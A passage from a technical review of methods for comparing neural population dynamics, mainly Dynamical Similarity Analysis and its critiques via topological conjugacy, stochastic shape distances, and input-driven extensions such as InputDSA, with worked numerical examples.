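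Single trials still differ. Suppose noise pushes the activity 0.4 above the average on one trial. The input is the same on every trial, so it does nothing to correct the push. One step later, the Holder is still 0.4 above the average, but the Leaker is only 0.2 above it, and after another step 0.1. In the bistable system, a push near the midpoint would grow. For a linear system, if **δ** is the difference between a single trial and the average, then

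**δ**ₜ₊₁ = **Aδ**ₜ + new noise

The input cancels, leaving only the system's own rule **A** and the noise. DSA can use this because it fits its rule to single trials. The averages are the same in all three systems, so any difference between the fitted rules must come from these deviations.

The researchers simulated 100 versions of each system, with 200 noisy trials per version, and ran DSA with 100 delays and a rank of 50. A linear classifier identified the type of system almost perfectly from the DSA distances, while Procrustes distance could not separate the types. But the comparison favored DSA, because Procrustes distance received only the average paths. These were identical by design, so no measure could have found a difference in them. A fairer comparison would also give Procrustes distance the noise.

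### A geometric measure that includes the noise

Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, had already extended Procrustes distance in this way, for noisy responses to fixed stimuli. For activity that changes over time, their stochastic shape distance compares the average response **m** and the noise covariance **P** at every moment:

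*d*² = min over **Q** of Σₜ [(2 − *α*)|**m**₁(*t*) − **Qm**₂(*t*)|² + *α*𝓑²(**P**₁(*t*), **QP**₂(*t*)**Q**ᵀ)]

**Q** is a single rotation or reflection for the whole recording, and 𝓑 is the Bures distance between two covariance matrices. The analyst chooses *α*, between 0 and 2, to set how much the noise counts. When *α* is 0, the formula reduces to the Procrustes distance between the average paths.

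Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, showed in two examples that this measure can separate a network's own dynamics from the effects of its input, even though it compares each moment separately. In a linear system, the covariance changes at each step according to

**P**(*t*) = **AP**(*t* − 1)**A**ᵀ + **N**

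where **N** is the covariance of the new noise. Again the input does not appear. If the Holder and the Leaker start without noise and then receive noise with a variance of 1 at each step, the variance of the Holder's activity goes 1, 2, 3, while the Leaker's goes 1, 1.25, 1.31. The spread of the trials is enough to tell them apart.

This works only if both systems receive the same noise. In *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the three decision systems and adjusted the noise as well as the inputs, so that all three had the same average and spread at every moment. The stochastic shape distance could no longer tell the systems apart, but DSA could if the researchers chose its delays and rank well.

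Suppose one process keeps half its value at each step and receives noise with a variance of 0.75, while another keeps 90% and receives noise with a variance of 0.19. Both have a steady variance of 1, but the correlation between one moment and the next is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. DSA depends on this correlation, which a measure that treats each moment separately leaves out.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues proposed a third measure, causal optimal transport distance, which also compares the covariances between different time points. It matches the trajectories of one system to those of the other without using information from the future. However, it needs a lot of data, because with 10 units and 100 time points the covariance matrix is already as large as the one for 1,000 voxels.

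The table shows which measures separated the systems in three of their tests:

| Systems compared | Procrustes | Stochastic shape | DSA | Causal optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average and spread, different rules | No | No | Yes, with suitable settings | Yes |
| Same rule, different noise levels | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image generation from different prompts | No | Yes | No | Yes |

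DSA does not separate noise levels, which is arguably correct because the noise is not part of the rule. Noise can still affect function. If two line attractors have the same rule, the noisier one drifts faster and loses its memory sooner.

DSA's result in the last row is harder to defend. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues took two versions of an image generator that starts from random noise and refines it step by step. They recorded 60 trajectories for each of ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car", and repeated this with three random seeds. Trajectories for the same prompt should be closer than trajectories for different prompts. Judged by eye, the stochastic shape and causal distances showed this pattern and the DSA distances did not. This may be because the generator's step size changes as the image forms, while DSA fits a single rule to the whole process.

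### Bending a ring, then cutting it

In the first two experiments, the systems either shared their attractors or did not. Ostrow and colleagues' third experiment changes one network gradually. It uses a model of the cells that track which way an animal's head is pointing. The neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity on the ring marks the heading. A constant input moved the bump round at a roughly steady speed, with some noise. The researchers then transformed each neuron's activity *s* into

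*r* = 1/(1 + exp(−*βs*))

A larger *β* makes the bump narrower and bends the ring out of its plane. Every value of *s* gives a different value of *r*, and *r* changes smoothly with *s*, so the transformed system is topologically conjugate to the original by construction. This is more certain than a conjugacy inferred from a search for fixed points.

They raised *β* from 0.1 to 4 and measured each version's distance from the first. Procrustes distance changed substantially, while DSA distance, computed with 10 delays and a rank of 1,000, stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. It is not obvious that 0.12 is small, because in Ostrow and Murphy's tutorial the distance between a steady oscillation and a random walk was only 0.10. A useful comparison is how much the distance changes when the topology of such a network does change.

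For this the researchers cut the ring by removing neurons. Each neuron connects to its neighbours up to a certain distance along the ring. If that distance is 40 neurons and the researchers remove 10, some connections still span the gap. If they remove 40, none do. They described the cut by

*α* = 1 − (neurons removed)/(connection length)

so *α* is 1 for the whole ring, 0.75 after removing 10 neurons and 0 after removing 40. Anything below 1 is a line segment, at first still curved almost into a ring. This time the input switched direction at random so that the bump would not get stuck at one end.

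The researchers compared every version with the fully cut one. The DSA distance stayed near 0 for most values of *α*, then jumped to almost π/2 (about 1.57) as the ring closed. 0.12 is small compared with that jump, but the comparison is rough because the two parts of the experiment used different inputs and ranks.

The jump came at an *α* of about 0.9, slightly before the ring was complete. Ostrow and colleagues had expected this because of the noise, which can presumably carry the bump across a small gap. A ring with a gap is a line, so DSA is strictly speaking wrong at that point, but a bump that can cross the gap behaves much as it would on a ring.

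These results validate DSA for one kind of deformation and one change of topology. They don't establish that DSA is invariant to every reversible relabelling, and Godara and colleagues have since found conjugate systems that DSA scores as different.

### Telling learning rules apart

The fourth experiment treats learning as a dynamical system. A learning rule determines how a network's weights change at each training step, so networks that follow the same rule should change in similar ways even if they start from different weights.

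Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained image-recognition networks with four learning rules and recorded 21 summary statistics of the networks' weights and activity during training. Ostrow and colleagues drew 50 sets of these records for each rule, applied DSA with a lag of 4 and a rank of 45, and trained a linear classifier on the distances. The classifier identified the learning rule of held-out sets with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaged over a wide range of DSA settings, the accuracy was 81%.

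Nayebi and colleagues' linear classifier had reached about 55%. DSA's figure was much higher, but the two may not be directly comparable. DSA worked on whole sets of training records, which could have made the rules easier to recognise, and the 55% applies only to their linear method.

A second test used small three-layer networks, 50 trained with each of four learning rules. Two of the rules were variants of feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections. DSA grouped these two variants together. When they were counted as one rule, a classifier identified the networks' learning rules with 89% accuracy.

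In both tests the researchers knew the learning rules but had no independent description of the dynamics the rules produced. High accuracy shows that DSA distances carry information about the rule, but not what that information is. Something as simple as a difference in learning speed might be enough to produce high accuracy.

### Later uses

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested DSA on networks that learn a task in parts. Laura Driscoll and colleagues had studied fixed points and found that a network can combine dynamics from simpler tasks. For example, one task is to remember across a delay which of two stimuli was stronger, and another is to choose the weaker one. A network that has to choose the weaker stimulus after a delay combines the dynamics of both.

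Networks that first practised all the parts of a task should end up closest to a network that learned the whole task directly, followed by those that practised some of the parts, then untrained networks. Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks on each schedule. DSA gave the predicted order, while CKA and Procrustes distance did not. However, the similarity measured by DSA did not increase steadily as networks shared more of their practice tasks.

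Networks with a larger DSA distance also tended to differ more in accuracy. Guilhot and colleagues present this as a link between dynamics and computation, but the distance explained only 12% of the variance, and accuracy is a crude measure of what a network computes. In a simpler test with simulated attractors and added noise, DSA was only slightly better than the other two measures.

Other researchers use DSA to map the different solutions that networks find. Murray (2025), in *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic*, trained 90 networks to decide whether three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, add up to a multiple of 3. Some learned a phase code, in which activity ran around a closed loop and each number shifted its position by a fixed amount, so the final position gave the remainder. Another network had point attractors arranged in a hexagon, and each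 number moved the network's activity clockwise from one to the next. A third network had its attractors along a line.

Networks using the phase code occupied their own region on a map of the DSA distances. Murray confirmed the mechanism of the phase-code network by nudging its activity at different points of the cycle and measuring the resulting shift. The paper describes only one representative network for each solution, so the map does not show that neighbouring networks always share a mechanism.

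There is less evidence from brains. Ostrow and colleagues left neural recordings to future work. Bertram and colleagues' study of mouse neurons, described earlier, included DSA, but it compared a population with subsets of the same population. Tests on artificial networks are also informative because researchers know the dynamics independently of DSA, whereas they rarely have the equations of a brain circuit and cannot simply search it for fixed points.

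Some applications give DSA little data, even in artificial networks. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies it to models of 12 cognitive tasks, with trials of only six time steps. With one delayed copy, each trial gives four examples of the state moving one step forward. Three of the tasks have 20 trials each, so each of those tasks gives 80 examples.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies, covering 3,400 networks and four tasks. It used the average DSA distance between networks to measure how much their dynamics varied. When a task was harder, for instance because it had more channels to remember, the networks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Larger networks were more similar in both dynamics and weights.

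The result for harder tasks fits the idea that fewer solutions can meet stricter demands. However, Huang and colleagues kept the DSA settings the same across versions of a task, as a fair comparison required. A harder version probably spreads activity over more directions, so the same rank would capture a smaller share of that activity. That alone could change the average distance.

They also tested the networks outside their training conditions by doubling the delay or the trial length. Networks whose internal responses changed more during training had more similar dynamics on the original task, but their errors on the longer trials varied more from one network to another. A small DSA distance on one set of trials therefore does not guarantee that two networks will behave alike on other trials.

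## Whether a DSA distance shows that two systems are dynamically equivalent

The tests on artificial networks show that DSA can distinguish particular kinds of dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues make the broader claim that DSA "quantifies how far two dynamical systems are from being conjugate". If that holds in general, a distance of zero means two systems have the same dynamics up to a relabelling of states, and a clearly nonzero distance means they do not.

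### What conjugacy requires

Let *f* be the rule that takes each state of one system to its next state, and let *g* be the rule of the other system. The two are topologically conjugate if some relabelling *h* satisfies

*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every state *x*

or *h* ∘ *f* = *g* ∘ *h* for short. On the left, the first system takes a step and *h* relabels the result. On the right, *h* relabels the state and then the second system takes a step. The relabelling must be continuous and have a continuous inverse, so it can bend and stretch the space of states but not tear it.

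If *x* is a resting state of the first system, then *f*(*x*) = *x*, so *g*(*h*(*x*)) = *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) is a resting state of the second. The same reasoning works over any number of steps, so *h* maps each cycle to a cycle of the same length. Conjugate systems therefore have the same number of resting states and the same number of cycles of each length, even if their activity traces out different shapes.

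The case for DSA rests on the Koopman operator's eigenvalues. Suppose a measurement *u* of the second system changes by the same factor *λ* at every step, so that *u*(*g*(*y*)) = *λu*(*y*). We can apply *u* to the first system too, by relabelling its state first:

*u*(*h*(*f*(*x*))) = *u*(*g*(*h*(*x*))) = *λu*(*h*(*x*))

This measurement changes by the same factor, so every eigenvalue of one system is also an eigenvalue of the other. When the fitted matrices are normal, the DSA distance depends only on their eigenvalues.

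Ostrow and colleagues also sketch an argument in the other direction. For the states that settle to one attractor, a suitable relabelling turns a nonlinear system into a linear one. If two linear systems have the same eigenvalues, an invertible matrix usually turns one into the other. Composing these relabellings gives a conjugacy between the two nonlinear systems. But the sketch covers only one attractor at a time, and a flip-flop network has eight. The argument also holds only if the finite matrix that DSA fits has captured the eigenvalues of an operator that is generally infinite-dimensional.

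### Alignments that no relabelling could produce

Godara and colleagues base their objection to DSA's orthogonal alignment on what a relabelling does to measurements. Let Φ(*x*) be a list of measurements of the first system and **F** the matrix that carries them forward one step, and let Ψ and **G** be the same for the second system. If *h* is a conjugacy, there is a matrix **P** that converts Φ(*x*) into Ψ(*h*(*x*)), and it satisfies

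**PF** = **GP**

This looks like the alignment in DSA, with **P** in place of **C**. But *h* determines every entry of **P**, while DSA allows **C** to be any orthogonal matrix, whether or not a relabelling could produce it.

Many orthogonal matrices could not come from a relabelling of states. Suppose the measurements are a constant and *x* itself. An orthogonal matrix can swap the two, but no relabelling can, because a constant measurement stays constant when the states get new labels. Godara and colleagues give a more general criterion. Relabelling preserves products, so if it turns *u* into *v*, it must also turn *u*² into *v*², and a typical orthogonal matrix breaks this rule.

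Many relabellings also give a **P** that is not orthogonal. If the states of a one-dimensional system are spread evenly over an interval, **P** is orthogonal only when *h* does not stretch or squeeze any part of the interval. A mirror reflection meets this condition, but doubling every value does not.

### Coins, dice and a false match

Godara and colleagues use a classical example to show that a perfect alignment can exist between systems that are not conjugate. Each state of the first system is a sequence of coin tosses, infinite in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. The second system is the same, but with throws of a three-sided die. Each state also includes one bit that never changes.

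If a state returns to itself after *n* steps, its sequence repeats every *n* places, so *n* symbols determine the whole sequence. There are 2ⁿ such sequences of coin tosses and 3ⁿ of die throws, and the extra bit doubles both counts. The counts are 4 and 6 for *n* = 1, and 16 and 54 for *n* = 3. A conjugacy would have to pair these states one to one, which is impossible when the counts differ, so the two systems are not conjugate.

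Yet the Koopman operators of the two systems match exactly. If a measurement reads the symbol at one place, its forecast for the next step reads the symbol one place along, the forecast after that reads the next place, and so on. The measurements therefore form endless chains, and the operator moves each measurement one link along its chain. Both systems have infinitely many chains, which can be paired off, so the number of symbols cannot be recovered from the operator.

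The same thing happens in the finite version that DSA uses. Suppose an analyst records the current symbol, subtracts the average and stacks delayed copies. Past throws do not help to predict the next one, so for both systems the best linear rule moves each reading one place down the stack and predicts the average for the new one. The DSA distance is therefore zero, apart from sampling error.

The rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) would give the same result. Each state of this chaotic rule exactly determines the next, but over a long run its successive readings are uncorrelated, like die throws. Least squares uses only the correlations between readings at different times, so DSA with delayed copies of *x* cannot distinguish this rule from dice.

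### A missed match that whitening repairs

The opposite error appears in the earlier example in which the second unit of Network P drives the first:

**A** = [0.9, 1; 0, 0.5]

The eigenvalues are the same as Network P's, but the orthogonal distance from Network P's matrix is about 0.85. The two networks are nevertheless conjugate. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two activities in the connected network. After one step, the combination *x*₁ + 2.5*x*₂ becomes

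0.9*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2.5 × 0.5*x*₂ = 0.9(*x*₁ + 2.5*x*₂)

An observer who recorded this combination instead of *x*₁ would see one quantity that keeps 90% and another that keeps 50%, as in Network P. The relabelling is a shear, which changes the angles between directions, so no rotation can reproduce it.

Ostrow and colleagues knew of this limitation. They note that **C** could be any invertible matrix if a researcher cares only about conjugacy, although the result would no longer be a metric. Either this change or the eigenvalue-only option in their software reduces the distance in this example to zero.

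There is also a reply that leaves DSA as it is. The figure of 0.85 compares the networks' own matrices, but DSA whitens the data before it fits anything. Suppose the stacked measurements of one system are **z** and those of the other are **Hz**, where **H** is any invertible matrix. Let **S** be the covariance of **z**, and let **W** and **W**′ be the matrices that whiten the two sets, so that **WSW**ᵀ = **I** and **W**′(**HSH**ᵀ)**W**′ᵀ = **I**. The matrix that takes the first set of whitened coordinates to the second is **Q** = **W**′**HW**⁻¹. Since **W**⁻¹(**W**⁻¹)ᵀ = **S**,

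**QQ**ᵀ = **W**′**HSH**ᵀ**W**′ᵀ = **I**

So **Q** is orthogonal, and DSA can find it. Whitening has turned the shear into a rotation, and the distance is zero.

This works only if each path in one recording is a relabelled copy of a path in the other, which is rarely true of recordings from two separate networks. If Network P and the connected network each receive independent noise of equal strength in both units, whitening reduces the distance from 0.85 to about 0.25. The distance doesn't reach zero because noise that is equal across the units of one network becomes unequal after the shear.

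The analyst must also keep every direction that carries information. DSA ranks directions by variance, and a linear change of coordinates can make a large signal small. If truncating to the chosen rank removes a signal from one system but not the other, whitening cannot restore it.

### Testing relabellings directly

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which considers only alignments that come from relabellings. The analyst first chooses a family of candidates *h*_θ, where *θ* is an adjustable number or set of numbers. For each candidate, least squares finds the matrix **P**_θ that best converts Φ(*x*) into Ψ(*h*_θ(*x*)) over a sample of states. The score is the smallest remaining mismatch:

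*d* = min over *θ* of ‖**P**_θ**F** − **GP**_θ‖ / ‖**P**_θ‖

Because **P**_θ need not be square, the two systems can have different numbers of measurements.

Godara and colleagues compared CSA with DSA on the logistic maps *x* → *kx*(1 − *x*), using ten values of *k* between 2, where the state settles to a single point, and 4, where it is chaotic. Each method produced a table of distances between the ten systems. They then replaced one copy of every system with a conjugate version, made by relabelling *x* as *x* + *θ* sin(π*x*), and recomputed the table. A method that ignores relabelling should give the same table. As *θ* rose towards 0.3, the correlation between the old and new tables stayed near 1 for CSA and fell below 0.5 for DSA. CSA also recovered the value of *θ* used.

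Another test kept the systems the same and changed only the measurements. One copy was measured with 25 sine and cosine functions of the state, and the other with 25 polynomials. The correlation with the reference table was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. This is a slightly odd test of DSA, because nobody would deliberately measure two systems with such different functions. Godara and colleagues reply that a similar mismatch arises by accident in ordinary use, since DSA chooses its coordinates separately for each system.

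To show this, they used delay embedding, the setting DSA was designed for. They took systems whose distance from a resting point shrinks to 0.5 or 0.8 of its value at each step, and made a conjugate copy of each with a wavy relabelling of the interval from 0 to 1. Each system provided 50 trajectories of 150 steps. At a rank of 20, the CSA distance between a system and its copy was at most about 0.08. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became more pronounced.

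Those last figures probably overstate the problem, because Godara and colleagues left out the whitening when they fitted DSA's matrices here. But whitening would not remove the problem, as a simpler example shows. Suppose one system follows *x* → 0.8*x*, and the recording of the other is *y* = *x* + *x*³. This relabelling is smooth and reversible everywhere. At each step, the *x* part of *y* shrinks to 0.8 of its value and the *x*³ part to 0.512, so a recording of *y* contains two decay rates, while a recording of *x* contains one.

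DSA needs the same rank for both systems. At rank 1, the analyst loses part of *y*. At rank 2, the description of *x* gains a direction that contains only measurement noise or rounding error, which whitening then enlarges. The theorem about shared eigenvalues still holds, since *x*³ is also a measurement of the first system and decays at 0.512, but recording *x* alone never reveals this. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) still describes the method's aim as estimating topological conjugacy. Its rule of using the larger of two estimated ranks would keep all of *y* here, but would also add the extra direction to the description of *x*.

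CSA had a large advantage in all these experiments. Godara and colleagues always gave it a family of relabellings that included the true one, so it only had to find one or two numbers. In the delay-embedding test, it also used the systems' equations to calculate the measurements at any state. Researchers who record from a brain have neither such a family nor the equations. Godara and colleagues say they wanted to isolate a mathematical issue rather than offer a finished tool, and the design is reasonable for that purpose.

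They suggest flexible families, such as invertible neural networks, for harder cases, but these could create false matches of their own. A relabelling could map nearly all the sampled states close to one resting state of the second system. The second system's measurements would then hardly vary across those states or from one step to the next, so **P**_θ**F** and **GP**_θ would nearly agree whatever the first system does. If the measurements include a constant, the score would be close to zero.

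Godara and colleagues conclude that a DSA distance, small or large, cannot settle whether two systems share their dynamics. They are right that it cannot prove this either way, but a small distance can still be evidence of shared dynamics if networks with different dynamics seldom produce one. The tests on decision systems and flip-flop networks suggest that this is true for some kinds of network.

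### Whether speed is part of the computation

Consider two systems with one unit each, *x* → 0.5*x* and *x* → 0.8*x*. They are conjugate through

*h*(*x*) = sign(*x*)|*x*|^0.322

because 0.5 to the power 0.322 is 0.8. The sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 in the first system becomes 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, which is what the second system does. Yet the DSA distance between the two rules is 0.3. Comparing eigenvalues does not help, because 0.5 and 0.8 are the eigenvalues.

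This is consistent with the proof that conjugate systems share their eigenvalues, because the first system does have a measurement that shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step: *h* itself. But *h* is infinitely steep at zero, and no ordinary fit would include it. If we allow measurements like this, then |*x*|ᵖ is also allowed for any positive *p*, and it is multiplied by 0.5ᵖ at each step. Every number between 0 and 1 then becomes an eigenvalue of both systems, so comparing their eigenvalues is pointless.

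If we allow only smooth measurements, the eigenvalues become informative, but only smooth relabellings preserve them. Differentiating both sides of *h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) at the resting state gives 0.5*h*′(0) = 0.8*h*′(0), so *h*′(0) = 0 and the inverse of *h* cannot be smooth. So even under ideal conditions, DSA measures closeness to a smooth conjugacy, which is stricter than topological conjugacy.

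For many questions the stricter relation is better. Topological conjugacy puts a memory that loses half its content at every step in the same class as one that loses 0.1% per step and takes 693 steps to lose half. It puts the Holder, which loses nothing, in a different class. After a ten-step trial, though, the slower memory still has 99% of its content and is hard to tell from the Holder. The ordinary DSA distance between the slower memory and the Holder is 0.001, while the distance between the slower memory and the faster one is 0.499. A researcher who studies memory would probably want distances like these.

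Speed matters less if the claim is that two animals reach a decision by settling into one of two attractors. One animal may simply be slower, and the DSA distance would then count against a true claim. Some differences in speed also rule out conjugacy. Two systems can be conjugate even if activity decays faster in one than in the other, but an oscillation that takes ten steps is never conjugate to one that takes twelve.

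### Aligning the flow itself

Diffeomorphic vector field alignment for learned models (DFORM) ignores speed by default. It works with systems in continuous time, where each state has an arrow that gives the direction and speed of its motion, and it searches for a smooth relabelling *φ* that makes the arrows of one system point the same way as those of the other:

(∂*φ*/∂*x*) *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) *g*(*φ*(*x*))

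Here *f* and *g* give the arrows, and ∂*φ*/∂*x* describes how *φ* stretches and turns them. The positive number *c*(*x*) is the ratio of the two speeds and may differ from state to state. The software has a setting that requires *c*(*x*) to be 1 everywhere, so that the speeds must also match.

A neural network learns the map *φ*. The score, called orbital similarity, is the average cosine of the angle between matched arrows. DFORM calculates it in both directions and reports the lower average. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* warns that a network could inflate the score by squeezing states into a region where the arrows are easy to match. DFORM therefore normally averages over states chosen in advance in the target system, not over the states where *φ* puts them.

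One test compared two oscillators whose cycles had different shapes. The best linear relabelling gave an average cosine of 0.904 and the best nonlinear one gave 0.971, and only the nonlinear one followed the irregular bends of the cycle. Another test compared five versions of a small network: a line attractor, two with a single resting state and two with several. Similarity was almost perfect within each pair and much lower between the pairs. The line attractor was fairly similar to both pairs, although it is conjugate to neither. That makes sense, because a slight change to the network's connections is enough to turn a line attractor into either of the other kinds.

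The same work raises a further objection to methods that align linear approximations. In some runs, the alignment matched the networks' behaviour near the origin almost perfectly but put their other resting states in the wrong places. DSA does not produce a map between the original states, so a researcher cannot check for this error. According to the paper, though, restricting the search to rotations and reflections, as DSA does, leaves far fewer wrong solutions.

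The relabelling DFORM finds is not unique. Sliding every state forward along its path by the same amount of time leaves all the arrows unchanged, so even a perfect score does not establish which state of one system corresponds to which state of the other. The score also has no natural threshold. In a comparison between models of 30 people's resting brain activity and a simple oscillation, models with a stable cycle scored above roughly 0.8, but so did some without one. DFORM also needs the equations of both systems. For a brain, that means fitting a model first, and any error in the model carries over to the comparison.

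### Matching systems to ideal types

Ságodi and Park (2025), in *Dynamical Archetype Analysis*, question whether conjugacy is the right thing to test for, because it concerns what a system would do if it ran forever, while many decisions take a few hundred milliseconds. They also object that DSA's limited rank can hide features such as cycles and multiple attractors. Their method compares each system with a library of archetypes, which are idealized systems such as a fixed point, a cycle or a perfect ring attractor.

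For each archetype, the method learns a smooth relabelling that maps the archetype's trajectories as closely as possible onto the recorded ones. It reports the remaining error and how much the relabelling differs from one that changes nothing. Speed matters because the method compares trajectories moment by moment, but an archetype can have an adjustable rate, such as the frequency of a cycle.

Ságodi and Park tested this on ring attractors. When they bent the ring without breaking it, the relabelling became more complicated, as it should. They also altered the network's rule so that the continuous ring of resting states broke up. Even a tiny change of this kind destroys conjugacy, but the error grew only slowly, because activity still drifted very gradually around what had been the ring. In Ostrow and colleagues' earlier test with a cut ring, by contrast, the DSA distance changed abruptly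 when the ring was nearly closed.

A standard bound explains why short trials are so forgiving. If the alteration changes the speed or direction of motion by at most *ε* at any state, and *L* limits how quickly nearby paths can separate, then after time *T* the altered path lies within

*ε*(*e*^(*LT*) − 1)/*L*

of the original. With *ε* = 0.01 and *L* = 1, the limit is 0.017 after one unit of time and 1.5 after five. Two systems that are interchangeable in a short task may therefore come apart in a longer one, and the researcher has to say which duration the claim covers.

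An archetype match also depends on which archetypes the library contains. A network that works in a way the library doesn't cover will still have a nearest archetype. *Characterizing Nonlinear Dynamics via Smooth Prototype Equivalences* (2025) describes a related method and treats even a partial match as useful for locating and categorising a system's behaviour. That is sensible for a first description of unfamiliar data, but a partial match is not enough to show that a brain and a model are equivalent, since both could be close to the same archetype and differ from it in different ways.

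## Inputs, partial recordings and fitting choices in DSA

DSA fits a rule to a recording of each system and compares the rules, assuming that they describe the systems themselves. But the recordings also depend on external input, the activity of unrecorded neurons, and how the analyst sampled and processed the data. Each of these can make identical systems look different, and some can hide real differences between systems.

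### How an input gets into the rule

Suppose a system has one unit, which keeps half its activity at each step and adds an input *u*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.5*x*ₜ + *u*ₜ

If each input is unrelated to the ones before it, a one-step fit to a long recording returns 0.5, the correct answer. Now let the input vary slowly, so that successive values have a correlation of 0.9. When *x* is high, recent inputs were probably high, so the next input will probably be high too. The regression has only *x* with which to explain this persistence. If the system keeps a share *a* of its activity and the input's correlation shrinks by a factor *ρ* with each step, the fit returns

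(*a* + *ρ*) / (1 + *aρ*)

which here is 1.4/1.45, or about 0.97. Going by that number, the activity takes 20 steps to halve, when it really takes one. Two identical copies of the system, one with each kind of input, would have an ordinary DSA distance of 0.47.

Delayed copies do not solve the problem. With one delayed copy, the best rule for the slowly driven system is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 1.4*x*ₜ − 0.45*x*ₜ₋₁

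and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. The system's own decay rate is now in the fit, but so is the input's, and nothing in the recording shows which is which. A system that keeps 90% of its activity and receives an input with a correlation of 0.5 gives exactly the same rule. DSA would put these two systems at distance zero, although one forgets far faster than the other.

The theory of delay embedding predicts this mixing. *Distance preservation in state-space methods for detecting causal interactions in dynamical systems* (2023) explains a version of Takens' theorem for driven systems, in which delayed readings of the driven system alone can generally reconstruct both that system and the one driving it. *BRAID* (2025) warns that researchers who ignore inputs when modelling brain recordings can likewise mistake the inputs' dynamics for the brain's own. Inputs that vary between trials do not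 cancel out, unlike the input in the earlier test with three decision systems, which was the same on every trial.

### Fitting the input separately

If the analyst has recorded the input, the obvious remedy is to include it in the regression. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, did this by fitting two matrices at once:

**x**ₜ₊₁ = **Ax**ₜ + **Bu**ₜ

The state matrix **A** describes how the system's next state depends on its current state, and the input matrix **B** describes how it depends on the input. In the example, this regression returns 0.5 for **A** and 1 for **B**, however slowly the input varies.

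Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, turned this model into a comparison between systems. For each system they build the matrix

**K** = (**B**, **AB**, **A**²**B**, …)

which lists the effect of a single pulse of input immediately, one step later, two steps later, and so on. For the system in the example, the list is 1, 0.5, 0.25. If the system kept 90% of its activity, it would be 1, 0.9, 0.81, and if the system received the input twice as strongly, it would be 2, 1, 0.5. The combined distance is

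min over **C** of ‖**CK**₁ − **K**₂‖²

where **C** is again a rotation or reflection. With the best **C**, the analyst can then calculate a state distance from **CA**₁**C**ᵀ − **A**₂ and an input distance from **CB**₁ − **B**₂. Because **C** appears only once in the combined formula, this is an ordinary Procrustes problem with an exact solution. Finding **C** takes about a millisecond, compared with about a second for the search in DSA.

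Huang and colleagues state that the combined distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one system into the other. This holds only if the input reaches every part of the state. Suppose two systems each have two units, and the input affects only the first, which keeps 50% of its activity at each time step in both systems. The second unit keeps 90% in one system and 20% in the other. The combined distance is zero because both systems have the same **K**, but the state distance is 0.7, which is a good reason to report both.

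Another problem is that unrecorded neurons can cause part of **A** to be included in the estimate of **B**. Suppose a pulse of input reaches a recorded neuron and an unrecorded one, and the unrecorded neuron passes it on to the recorded one a step later. A regression on past recordings and past inputs attributes the second arrival to the input, and so to **B**, although it came through the system's own connections, which **A** describes.

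Huang and colleagues therefore use subspace identification, a method from control engineering that treats the recordings as a partial view of a hidden state. It first removes from the later recordings whatever the later inputs can explain. It then keeps only the part of the remainder that the earlier recordings and inputs predict, which also discards much of the noise. An SVD of the result gives an estimate of the hidden states, and a regression on those states and the inputs gives **A** and **B**. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) uses the ordinary regression instead, which is reasonable because its networks are simulated and every unit is available.

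### How well InputDSA separates the two

To test the method, Huang and colleagues combined two state matrices with two input matrices to make four systems. Each had 20 dimensions, of which they recorded only two, for 5,000 time steps. They ran each system four times and asked whether runs with the same matrix ended up close together. The silhouette score measures this. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 when runs are no closer to their own group than to the next one. One set of simulations gave these scores:

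| Method | Grouping by state matrix | Grouping by input matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DSA | 0.60 | Not available |
| Separate matrices, ordinary regression | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Separate matrices, subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace identification also did best across 100 repetitions. When the researchers enlarged the systems to as many as 1,000 dimensions but still recorded only two, the state scores fell gradually while the input scores stayed high.

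The test was easier than many real comparisons. One input matrix had much larger entries than the other, and a difference in input strength is easier to detect than a difference in the route the input takes into the system. All the runs also used the same kind of slowly varying noise as input, so the test did not include identical systems whose inputs have different timescales, the case where ordinary DSA fails most clearly.

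### What the analyst must know about the input

The regression can separate the effects of the input and the state only if the input varies enough, and independently enough of the state. Suppose the input in the one-unit example is feedback, with *u* = −0.3*x*. The activity then follows *x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.2*x*ₜ, and state and input factors of 0.5 and 1, 0.8 and 2, or 0.2 and 0 all fit the recording equally well. Some feedback is harmless, provided the input isn't a linear function of the state. The model also assumes that inputs add to the activity, so it doesn't cover a signal that changes the rule itself, for instance by slowing the leak while an animal pays attention.

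Researchers seldom know the exact input to a brain region, so they use a substitute such as the sounds they played. Errors in the substitute bias both the state matrix and the input matrix. Huang and colleagues derive a formula for this bias for one unit and ordinary regression. In the example with the slowly varying input, the true state and input coefficients are 0.5 and 1. The formula gives estimates of 0.64 and 0.70 when the error has a tenth of the input's variance, and 0.88 and 0.19 when the two variances are equal. The input coefficient shrinks, and the state coefficient grows because it now includes some of the persistence that the input caused.

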